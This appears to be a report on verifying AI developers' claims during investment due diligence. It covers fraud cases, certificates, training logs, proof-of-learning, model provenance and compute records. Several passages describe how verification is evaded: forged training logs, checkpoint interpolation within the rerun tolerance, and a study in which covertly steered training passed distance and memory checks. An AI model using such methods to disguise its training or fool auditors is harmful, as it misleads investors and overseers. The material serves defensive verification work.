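In March 2025 a jury convicted Javice and Olivier Amar, Frank's chief growth officer, of bank fraud, wire fraud, securities fraud and conspiracy. That September, Hellerstein sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison and ordered her to repay $287.5 million jointly with Amar (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison For $175 Million Fraud*). She appealed in November (MLex, *Frank founder Javice appeals US fraud conviction, prison sentence*, 2025). In March 2026 Hellerstein refused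 to throw out her conviction over two of his clerks' ties to the bank's outside law firm (Stempel, *US judge will not toss Charlie Javice conviction for defrauding JPMorgan*, 2026).

#### The question the third party receives

An outside firm verifies only what it is asked to verify. If an investor asks an accounting firm to confirm that a developer's training log lists two million chip-hours, the firm will add up the entries and confirm the total. Verifying that the chips actually ran for those hours requires records from somebody other than the developer. A reviewer who receives an outside firm's report should therefore read the firm's instructions before its conclusions, and find out who supplied the material it examined.

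### What a signed warranty adds

A warranty, meaning a statement in the contract that the developer promises is true, makes lying more expensive but doesn't reveal the lie.

Suppose a false claim would bring a developer an extra $200 million, and the investor has a 30% chance of discovering the lie and winning in court. If the investor could recover the full $200 million, the expected cost of lying would be $60 million, so the developer would still profit, leaving aside prison and damage to its reputation. Contracts often limit the damages an investor can claim, and a limit of $20 million would reduce the expected cost to $6 million.

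A warranty also covers only what is written in the contract. Van Voris and Levitt reported Javice's argument that the merger documents contained no promise about the number of users, and according to the headline of Lee (2025), *In Charlie Javice Trial JPM Exec Thought BofA Was Bidding*, a JPMorgan executive admitted this at trial. The warranties apparently omitted the most important number in the deal. In its lawsuit, the bank instead cited general promises, such as that Frank had obeyed the law and disclosed every contract worth more than $50,000.

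One such contract, which Frank had not disclosed, was with a marketing firm. Frank paid the firm $105,000 for the details of 4.5 million real students on the day Acxiom received the invented list. JPMorgan Chase alleges that Frank put the payment on a company credit card and that the debt appeared in the final statement before closing, so the bank paid it. The statement may have shown only a card balance, but anyone who asked for the card bill would have wanted to know why a company that claimed four million student customers was buying a list of students.

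#### Disclaimers of reliance

A contract may also contain a disclaimer of reliance, in which the investor agrees that it relied only on the warranties in the contract. Someone who sues for fraud normally has to show that they relied on the false statement, so the disclaimer can defeat a claim about anything the founder said in a meeting or put in a pitch. In *ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), an influential Delaware case, the court would enforce such a disclaimer and a limit on damages, but would not protect a seller who had deliberately lied in the warranties. An investor should therefore make sure that the contract includes every fact the price depends on.

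Hellerstein explained in the opinion carried by Frank on Fraud that prosecutors don't need to prove reliance, so JPMorgan's careless checking was no defence for Javice. But a conviction may not return much money. According to Fortune (2025), Javice has to pay only 10% of her income after leaving prison, under an order that expires in 20 years. To repay the full $287.5 million by herself at that rate before the order expires, she would have to earn about $144 million a year.

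When an investor buys new shares in a developer, the company usually gives the warranties, so any damages come from a business that the investor partly owns and that may already have spent the money on chips. Paying in stages avoids this problem because the investor can withhold the next payment. Katten says that payments tied to technical milestones are common in AI acquisitions, but warns that the contract has to define each milestone and how to measure it.

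#### What signing can bring to light

Negotiating warranties does reveal some facts. Sellers list exceptions to each warranty to avoid liability for them, and an honest founder may remember a forgotten incident when a lawyer asks for that list, but a dishonest founder can sign without listing anything. Frank's contract included a promise that there had been no fraud as far as the company knew, and it defined the company's knowledge as what three people knew, two of whom were Javice and Amar.

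Warranties are especially useful against omissions, which are hard to detect in other ways. If the developer warrants that the data room contains every incident report since January 2025, leaving one out is a breach of contract. The investor still has to discover the omission, but if an employee mentions the missing report two years later, the investor has grounds for a claim.

Insurance can cover some of the loss from a false warranty. But Katten notes that underwriters may ask detailed questions about training data and model performance, and that exclusions for such risks are still changing. An investor relying on insurance should check the exclusions early, since the excluded risks may be the main ones in an AI deal.

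### Safety promises and written policies

Vague statements about safety are hard to enforce. Hellerstein told the Frank jury that fraud law does not cover "puffery", sales talk too general to matter to a reasonable investor, such as "expressions of optimism". A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously would probably count, and Safe Superintelligence's "one goal and one product" might too.

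A more useful warranty would read, "Since January 2026, no employee outside the testing team has used a new model before the team finished the tests in Schedule 3." A single entry in an access log could disprove it. Katten recommends similar precision for warranties about accuracy, which should specify the datasets, the testing period and the tolerated error. Developers can reasonably resist precise promises about future safety work, because nobody knows which tests will make sense in two years.

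Many developers also have a written safety policy, which may list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. The document proves little beyond the policy's existence, because a person can write one in an afternoon and a language model can draft one in a minute. Suppose 95% of careful developers have a policy, and so do 85% of careless ones because investors ask for it. Seeing a policy then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 53%. Finding no policy would be more informative, lowering that probability from 50% to 25%.

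A policy gives reviewers a list of things to check, though it can't show whether staff follow it. If it requires a model to pass certain tests before staff can use it, the developer should have a test report for every model, dated before staff got access. Earlier versions of the policy can be revealing too, especially if the company relaxed a limit shortly before one of its models would have crossed it.

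### Purchased certificates and the Delve allegations

Security certificates seem more reliable than policies because an outside auditor has examined the company. Investors most often see SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over data, such as limits on who can log in to which server. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a single date, and a Type II report covers how well they worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security.

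A genuine certificate may not cover the systems the investor cares about, because the company decides which ones the auditor examines. A developer could get a clean report on its office software and customer website while leaving out the servers that hold its model weights. The reviewer should read the full report, which lists the systems covered, instead of relying on the badge on the company's website.

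In March 2026 *Delve*, by the anonymous whistleblower DeepDelver, challenged the value of certificates obtained through Delve, a start-up that had raised $32 million. Its software promised to get companies certified in days instead of months. According to the summary in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and sent its customers to audit firms that approved reports without properly checking them. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 reports in the leaked files were nearly identical, down to a shared typing error.

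Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations, calling them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. WeMoral reports that he also described the source as a hacker. These replies are hard to reconcile, since a hacker would presumably have taken real files, but a leak can mix real files with invented ones. DeepDelver had named the AI company Lovable as a Delve customer, but Lovable said it was not one. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, cut ties with it, though an investor might do that to protect its reputation whether or not the claims were true.

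Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, because auditors use templates and small software companies often have much the same controls. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes a more damaging allegation, that Delve had written the auditors' conclusions in advance. If that is true, a start-up could in good faith have bought a worthless certificate and shown it to investors. IANS warns that liability may then fall on the companies that relied on the certificates.

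Asking the audit firm to confirm that it issued the report, the usual cross-check, would not have helped a reviewer here, because a firm that approved a report without doing the work would still truthfully confirm that it had issued it. A reviewer can learn more by testing a control directly, for example by asking an engineer to try to copy the model's weights from an ordinary employee's account.

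## Training logs and the origin of the model

The training log and saved checkpoints are the main evidence for a developer's claim that it trained a model itself, starting from random weights and using the data it lists. Software writes most of the log, adding a line every few seconds during training, usually long before the company looks for investors. Most documents in a data room are instead written by people, often with a reader in mind.

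### Inside a real log

A typical line in a training log gives the step number, the loss, the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) and the number of tokens processed per second. Other entries record checkpoints, hardware errors and scores on text kept out of training. Engineers usually add notes.

Meta published its engineers' notes in 2022 along with OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that trained on 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced machines more than 100 times. When the loss rose sharply, the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. Partway through, they tried a simpler training method, but progress stalled and they switched back.

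In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 466 interruptions to training in 54 days on 16,384 chips. Meta had planned 47. The other 419 came about every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over each day because the midday heat affected the chips.

### Spotless logs and invented ones

A log with no failures is suspicious if the training run was large. Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted roughly once every 2,100 chip-days. At that rate, a run on a thousand chips for 30 days would have about 14 interruptions, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a million. If the hardware were ten times as reliable, the chance would be about 24%, and a log with no failures would be only weak evidence of a problem. Such a log is normal for a run on eight chips for a week. An engineer may also have removed the failures to make the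 log easier for visitors to read, in which case the developer should still have the original.

But a messy log is easy to fake. Meta's logbook is public, and a language model could write a convincing imitation of it in an afternoon, including details such as tired engineers and a midday slowdown.

The numbers in a training log are no harder to fake than the notes. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, trained small networks part of the way, then filled in the rest of each log by repeating genuine statistics with a little random noise. They tested three anomaly-detection programs on pairs of logs, one faked and one genuine. Each program picked out the faked log at most 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The networks had at most 500,000 weights, but the statistics of a large model would be just as easy to copy.

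A reviewer therefore has to compare the log with something else. The cloud provider may have repair tickets for the failures in the log, dated the same days. An even easier check is to load a few checkpoints, measure their loss on the held-out text and compare the results with the log. A forger with only a text file would fail this check, but one with genuine checkpoints from a different run could pass by writing the log to match them.

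### Rerunning parts of the training

To catch that forger, the reviewer can repeat some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. It also records the settings, the order in which the model saw the data, and a hash of each batch of data.
2. The verifier checks where the run started. If the developer claims a random start, the first checkpoint has to look random. If training began from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
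3. The verifier chooses some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint and repeats the training steps with the same data and settings.
5. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint, and accepts the segment if the distance between them is within a set tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because two runs with identical instructions give slightly different weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A chip that does thousands of additions at once may not do them in the same order each time, and each training step starts from weights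 that carry the rounding errors of the previous step.

These errors grow large over a full training run. Jia and colleagues retrained a small image classifier from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. The retrained model's final weights were 0.955 times as far from the original model's as an unrelated model's were. After a single step, the distance was 0.001 on the same scale. Forcing the chips to use repeatable operations reduced the final distance to 0.569, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. A verifier therefore can't expect a match from repeating a whole run, but can check short segments by repeating them from saved checkpoints.

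The check on the starting weights can detect even brief training. In the same experiments, it could distinguish the weights from a random start after an average of seven training steps on one network and one step on another. A developer who fine-tuned somebody else's model therefore can't simply present that model as its first checkpoint. If the developer kept its code and random seed, the reviewer can also regenerate the starting weights.

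### How forgers exploit the tolerance

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as honest training. Other researchers soon showed how to do it with less. In one of their attacks, the forger takes a finished model and invents checkpoints on a straight line between random weights and the finished ones, spaced more closely than the tolerance. If the tolerance is a tenth of the total distance, eleven equal jumps are enough. The forger then alters the training data so that rerunning a segment barely moves the weights, which leaves the verifier's result within the tolerance of the next checkpoint.

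Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, pointed out that a verifier can defeat that attack by using short segments with a small tolerance. But they also found attacks that needed less computation and worked in more settings. They concluded that nobody can design a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

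They found a second weakness in how segments are chosen. In the original procedure, the verifier saves effort by rerunning only the segments in which the weights changed most, since forged segments tend to contain large jumps. A forger who knows this can arrange for the verifier to check only segments that will pass. Choosing segments at random removes that advantage, provided the developer hands over hashes of all its checkpoints before the verifier chooses.

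Nguyen and colleagues also divide the mismatch by the distance the weights moved during the rerun, so tiny fake jumps no longer look accurate. But on one type of image network, rounding errors raised their tolerance to as much as 84% of that distance. One forged segment passed because the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine.

### How many segments to rerun

A reviewer who reruns *n* randomly chosen segments has a chance of about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* of catching at least one false segment, where *s* is the fraction of segments that are false.

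Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified 5% of them. Rerunning 60 segments gives a reviewer a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. If an honest record would pass 98% of the time, a pass is about 21 times as likely for an honest record as for the falsified one, a likelihood ratio just above the rough threshold for verification. This assumes that every false segment fails when rerun. The ratio would be lower if the developer could keep some false segments within the tolerance.

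If only one of 1,000 segments is false, rerunning 60 gives a 6% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require rerunning 950. One false segment can be enough to hide where a model came from. A developer could start training a model from random weights, switch to a copy of somebody else's weights, and continue training from there. Only the segment containing the switch would be false.

Such a switch usually makes the weights jump. A reviewer who has all the checkpoints can measure how far the weights moved in each segment and rerun any that stand out, in addition to the randomly chosen ones. This takes very little computing. The forger could disguise the jump by inserting blended checkpoints between the two models, but then more segments would be false.

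Rerunning 60 of 1,000 segments takes about 6% of the computing used in the original run. If that run used a thousand chips for 30 days, the rerun would take 43,200 chip-hours, or a little under two days on the same machines. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost $108,000, which is a lot for a small fund but very little for an investor putting in a billion dollars.

### Testing what the model remembers

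*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check every segment without rerunning it. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. This advantage peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades. If a developer claims that a segment used certain text, the checkpoint at the end of that segment should predict the text unusually well. Blended checkpoints don't show this advantage because training didn't produce them.

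The test needs only a sample of the data. With 1% of each segment's text, the new checks took 1.3% as much computing as the original training. This excludes rerunning segments, which the team still recommends for suspicious ones. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and some used models with up to a billion. The memory effect was clearer in the larger models.

Choi and colleagues also proposed computing the random seed from a hash of the training data. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one document would change both unpredictably. A forger could no longer pick convenient starting weights or arrange the data to push the weights in a chosen direction. But the developer has to set the seed this way before training, and investors usually arrive afterwards.

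The memory test can confirm that the model trained on the data the developer listed, but it can't find extra data the developer left out, because the verifier doesn't know which text to try. Rerunning a segment of the training exposes extra data in that segment, but the verifier would probably miss a modest amount hidden in a few segments. A thousand leaked benchmark questions are a tiny part of a training set, so fresh test tasks remain the better defence against them.

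The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training. The model produces its own training data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data beforehand. If developers saved the attempts, a reviewer could still recompute the resulting weight changes.

The biggest obstacle in a deal is access. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier receives the training data, code and checkpoints and keeps them safe, but these may be nearly everything that a laboratory with no product owns. The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat the training. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on isolated machines that both sides trust, or having the developer rerun a chosen segment of the training while saving checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks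 one of the shorter segments between those checkpoints, and the two sides repeat this until the segment is small enough for the verifier to rerun on its own chips.

### Improvements in 2026

Research in 2026 has made these checks harder to fool, though often by asking more of the developer before or during training.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients, the directions in which training would move the weights, instead of the weights themselves. They tested three checks against an attacker who secretly steers a model towards chosen wrong answers while otherwise training it honestly. On a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the attack always got past a distance check based on proof-of-learning when the verifier compared checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. It got past a version of the memory test 86% of the time, but never past the gradient check. Auditing 5% of the run added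 about 14% to the computation. These results matter most to a customer who pays someone else to train a model. An investor has more reason to worry about a training run that never took place, which leaves much larger discrepancies.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which the developer's own software builds a signed record during training. The software stores a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at each step, and reruns about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. An outsider can check the record afterwards with little computation. For a model with 2 billion weights, the method added at most 19% to the training time. In the paper's tests, it also caught undeclared data, which the memory test missed.

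The method works only if the developer can't alter or imitate the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines. People have often broken software designed to keep secrets from the computer's owner. Forging a record would still take specialised skill. An investor could make such a record of the next large run a condition of a later payment.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust such a program. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that each training step used the declared data and weights, which the developer can combine into one certificate for the whole run. It also covers a kind of proof that takes less computation but certifies only that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks. The problem is the time needed to prove every step. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that took just under a second per step for a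 model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, 100,000 steps of a model with 100 billion weights would take about 30 years.

### Descent from another model

A reviewer can also examine a model's origin without training records by comparing its weights with those of other models. Training from scratch begins with random numbers, so two models trained separately would not be expected to match weight by weight. Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves much of the original pattern.

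A direct comparison of two models is easy to evade, because a developer can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing how the model behaves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses the same reordering to test whether two models are related. The tester makes many shuffled copies of one model, then compares the original and each copy with the other model. If the two models started from separate random weights, the original should match no better than its shuffled copies. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair, and they still worked after a long period of fine-tuning.

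The same paper offers a second test for cases where developers try to disguise a copy. This test matches the values passing through the two models as they process text. It works even if the models have different designs, and it can show which parts have a shared origin.

Both tests need the weights of both models. A reviewer on the developer's premises can compare the developer's model with every plausible open model, but not with a closed model that someone leaked or stole. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that use the original developer's training data instead of the suspected copy's weights. In practice, the original developer would have to run these tests, and the investor's non-disclosure agreement would probably prevent the reviewer from asking it to.

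A match also doesn't show who copied whom, or whether the copying broke any rule. Many open licences allow copying, and Subquadratic acknowledged that SubQ began with open weights. A match matters when the developer gave investors a different account of the model's origin.

#### Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices. This gives a curve from the first layer to the last for each of four types of matrix. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

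The group suspected "upcycling", which means copying parts of an ordinary model to make a larger one that uses only some of its parts for each token. To check, they examined a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly made this way and found that its curves still resembled the original's. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the group's post also cited copyright notices in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team.

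Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the next day, saying that it had not based the model on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had made key innovations in its design (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). It also described Pangu as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant rules (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The Decoder reported that someone had since deleted the accusers' analysis from GitHub.

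The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove copying. Yoon and colleagues reduced billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per curve, and smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance or because two teams made similar design choices. Some pairs within the Qwen family had correlations of about 0.9. The copyright notices are evidence that Huawei reused code, which Huawei accepts in general terms, but a company can train new weights with borrowed code. Both models are public, so investigators could compare individual neurons, which would be more convincing. Early checkpoints would be better still, because a model that began as a copy of Qwen has no genuine checkpoints from a random start.

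#### A false alarm in South Korea

A similar dispute in January 2026 shows that a poor measure of similarity can give a high score. Seok-Hyeon Ko, chief executive of Psionic AI, claimed that the South Korean start-up Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a model by China's Zhipu AI. According to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' layer normalization weights, which rescale the values inside a model.

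Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. These weights commonly start at 1 and stay positive, so even unrelated models can have a high similarity. If the weights in each model varied independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18, the similarity would be 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or about 97%. Subtracting each model's average weight first, as a correlation does, would reduce it to about zero.

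The day after the accusation, Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 others watched online, Digital Today reported. The dispute ended within days with a public apology and what Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, calls technical verification. A developer that has kept its checkpoints can evidently respond to such a charge quickly, so a reviewer can reasonably question a delay of three weeks.

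### Training on another model's answers

A developer can distill another model without using its weights, by collecting that model's answers and training a new model to imitate them. If the new model started from random weights, independence tests will correctly show separate origins, because they examine the starting weights and not the training data. The proof-of-learning record will also be genuine. The company can then truthfully say "We trained it from scratch", even though much of the model's ability may come from another developer's model.

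The reviewer has to check the training data to find out whether the developer trained on answers from another company's model. Large batches of answers from a commercial model often have a recognisable format, and the developer will have paid for them, so the bills are also worth checking. A model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT is weaker evidence, because the internet contains plenty of text by those models. If the developer admits using such answers, the reviewer can train one small model with them and another without them to see how much they contribute.

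An investor might care whether a model was distilled, meaning trained on the answers of another company's model, for two reasons. The other company's terms may forbid using those answers to train a competitor, which creates a legal risk. Catching up with a leading model by imitating it also costs less than overtaking it, so a distilled model is poor evidence that its developer can overtake the leader.

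### What a genuine record leaves out

Even a complete and accurate training log covers only one run. The developer may have trained twenty models and kept the one that scored best, and that model's log would look the same if it were the only one trained. Nguyen and colleagues state that their method checks whether a run followed its stated plan, but not how the researcher arrived at that plan. A reviewer has to ask the engineers why they made a particular choice, such as halving the learning rate in the third week.

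The reviewer also can't judge the model's quality from the record, so a controlled test is still needed. The reviewer should check that the last checkpoint has the same hash as the tested model. If the hashes differ, the company may have provided records for a different model from the one tested.

### What fits into a few weeks

The table gives rough estimates for a large language model whose developer cooperates and has kept its files.

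| Check | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log with repair tickets and messages | One or two days | The developer controls most of the records |
| Measure the loss of several checkpoints | A few hours | Needs a suitable server |
| Compare the weights with public models | One or two days | Cannot cover closed models |
| Measure the weight changes in every segment | About a day | The developer may have deleted checkpoints |
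| Rerun 60 of 1,000 segments | Two days to two weeks | Needs the data, the code and many chips |
| Obtain a signed record of the whole run | Too late for a finished run | The developer must install the software first |

Missing checkpoints are likely to be the most common problem. Training can resume properly only from a checkpoint that includes the optimizer state, the running averages that the software uses to adjust each step. With these, one checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and a thousand take up 1.4 petabytes. Many developers keep only a few checkpoints, which leaves long segments between them. Rerunning each segment then takes more compute and gives rounding errors longer to grow.

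The less demanding checks would fit into an ordinary deal, even though the average venture firm spends only 118 hours per deal on due diligence. Rerunning segments of training is realistic mainly for a large investment, or for an investor with its own chips and training engineers, such as Nvidia. Neither Nvidia nor Safe Superintelligence has said whether the "rare access" before their deal included logs or checkpoints. Investors seldom describe their methods, so it is unclear whether any has rerun part of a developer's training before investing.

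## Compute records

A developer can falsify its own training log, but a large run also leaves evidence with whoever supplies, houses and powers the chips. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". How verifiable it is depends on what the developer claims about it.

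### Possession, use, model and purpose

A developer may claim that it has certain chips, that it used them, that it used them for a particular model, or that it used a given share of them for a given purpose. The evidence for each of these claims is weaker than for the one before it.

A reviewer can count a developer's chips and check their serial numbers with the seller. It is harder to establish when the chips were running, but power records and cloud bills can help, because busy chips draw several times as much power as idle ones and cloud providers bill by the hour. These records don't show what the chips were computing. To connect the chips to a particular model, the reviewer needs the developer's own records, perhaps backed by rerunning some training segments.

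Claims about what compute was used for depend on labels that the developer chooses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's estimate for the week of July 13–20, 2026. Suppose a laboratory uses a million chip-hours for research in a month and labels 60,000 of them, also 6%, as safety work. It uses another 100,000 to teach a model to follow instructions, which makes the model both safer and more useful. If the laboratory relabels that run as safety work, the safety share rises to 16%, even though the work is the same.

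Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research and development compute, so the same work must take up a smaller share of all its compute, which includes what serves customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures. The evaluators could check whether a sample of jobs is labeled correctly, but someone would first have to define safety work.

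Developers can also lie about their compute, overstating it to look powerful or understating it to look efficient. A reviewer can check for overstatement by asking to see the chips, but checking for understatement requires ruling out chips that nobody mentioned. Even *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on recording everything that enters and leaves a computing cluster, does not cover undeclared chips elsewhere.

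### Working out what a run should have used

The rule of about six operations per weight for each token lets the reviewer estimate the compute for a language model's main training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens in the training run. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. The formula leaves out some of the work of attention, so its estimate is too low for very long texts.

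For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of the rated speed is a respectable result for a large run. At that speed, the run takes 4.4 million chip-hours, or 45 days on 4,096 chips.

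Electricity use can be estimated from the chip-hours. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and adding its share of the power for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling might bring the total to 1.4 kilowatts. Over 4.4 million chip-hours, that comes to 6.2 gigawatt-hours, which costs about $500,000 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour, the price assumed earlier for rerunning segments, would cost $11 million, usually with the electricity included.

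| Quantity | Expected value | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of training | 3.9 million tokens per second | Training log |
| Chip time | 4.4 million chip-hours | Scheduler records, cloud bill |
| Power while running | 5.7 megawatts | Data centre's meter |
| Electricity | 6.2 gigawatt-hours | Electricity bill |
| Rent | $11 million | Invoices, bank statements |

The reviewer first checks that the speed in the log, multiplied by the running time, gives 15 trillion tokens, and that the speed per chip doesn't exceed the chip's rated speed. Here each chip handles about 940 tokens per second, and its rated speed is equivalent to about 2,350. A log that shows 3,000 is wrong unless the run used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the rated speed.

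Next the reviewer compares the dates in the log with the meter readings, which should show nearly six megawatts for the same 45 days and dip where the log records interruptions. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, there would be about 88 interruptions. Someone who has the meter readings can forge a log to match them, so the reviewer should get the log before asking the data centre's operator for the readings.

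These comparisons are rough because the chip-hours needed depend on how efficiently the chips ran. The run would take 3.5 million chip-hours at 50% of the chips' rated speed and 5.9 million at 30%. A developer could therefore misstate its chip-hours by a fifth without being caught this way. But it is easy to distinguish fine-tuning from training from scratch, since training an existing model of the same size on another 150 billion tokens takes only 44,000 chip-hours and costs about $110,000. If a company's computing bills have never exceeded a few hundred thousand dollars, it did not train this model from scratch on rented chips.

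A developer's compute bills should normally be well above the estimated cost of the training run, because developers also pay for experiments and failed runs. If total spending almost exactly matches the cost of one successful run, either the developer had remarkably few experiments and failures or the records are incomplete. Large bills are only weak evidence that the run took place, since the developer may have used the chips to serve customers.

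The formula also has to fit the model. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights for each token, and N should count only that part. Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate because much of the time goes to generating attempts, which takes about two operations per weight for each token and usually runs at a lower share of the chips' rated speed. According to Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies*, pretraining, the first stage of training, made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate training data and to teach models to reason, and often nobody counts it. Two honest engineers could give very different totals for the same model, so the reviewer should ask which stages a figure includes.

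### Who could falsify the records

| Source | What it supports | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | The company has the chips | The developer, by showing machines that belong to someone else |
| Invoices | The company bought or rented the chips | The developer, or the seller too if the reviewer contacts it |
| Scheduler records | Which jobs ran, for whom and for how long | The developer's engineers |
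| Power readings | The chips were busy | The data centre's operator, or a developer that runs pointless work |
| Word of the cloud provider or chip supplier | Delivery, rental and hours | The provider or supplier, which may profit from the deal |

Many developers rent space in buildings that also house other companies' servers, so a visitor can't tell from the racks which machines the developer owns. The reviewer can write down serial numbers from machines picked at random and check with the supplier that the developer bought them. If a tenth of the machines belonged to other companies, checking 30 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

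A visit is more useful if the developer runs a training job during it. The developer can load a checkpoint of its large model and continue training it for an hour on text the reviewer brought. In the example, 4,096 chips should process about 14 billion tokens in that hour, and the metered power draw should rise to match. A company with half the chips couldn't train that fast at the same efficiency. The test verifies that the developer can use the chips on the day of the visit, though it may have rented some of them for the week.

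The scheduler is the program that assigns chips to jobs. Its records are the most informative of the five because they list each job's owner and name, which chips it used, and when it ran. They are also the easiest to change, since an administrator can edit the database and engineers type the job names themselves. The total number of chip-hours is harder to fake than the details of individual jobs if it matches a cloud provider's bill.

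In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips. Ansari judged cloud billing records usable now, because providers already collect chip-hours, chip types and power draw for business purposes. Their main weakness is that each provider's records cover only its own machines, so a developer that owns chips or uses several providers can choose which part of its compute use to show an investor. Ansari also found that none of the governments surveyed had an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. An investor therefore can't assume that a figure filed with a regulator is more reliable than one in the developer's pitch.

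A chip supplier knows what it shipped but usually not how the chips were used. It may also be an investor in the developer, as Nvidia is in Safe Superintelligence, in which case its account is not independent evidence.

Power readings can reveal when a chip is training a model rather than answering requests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software trained on the current drawn while the chip was idle or answering requests raised an alarm when the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, half of them within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

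The method depends on a sample that contains only ordinary work. The software set its alarm threshold from 340 five-second windows of such work. Adding 18 windows of training to this sample made the software miss training that ran alongside other work, and it gave no warning that anything was wrong.

An investor usually has the opposite worry, that chips supposedly used for training are doing lighter work or sitting idle. Kimpson cites an earlier study in which a program distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on kinds of model it had not seen before. But current measurements don't reveal which model is running, and they can't be taken after a run has ended. Kimpson's test also used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, so it was far smaller than a run on 4,096 chips.

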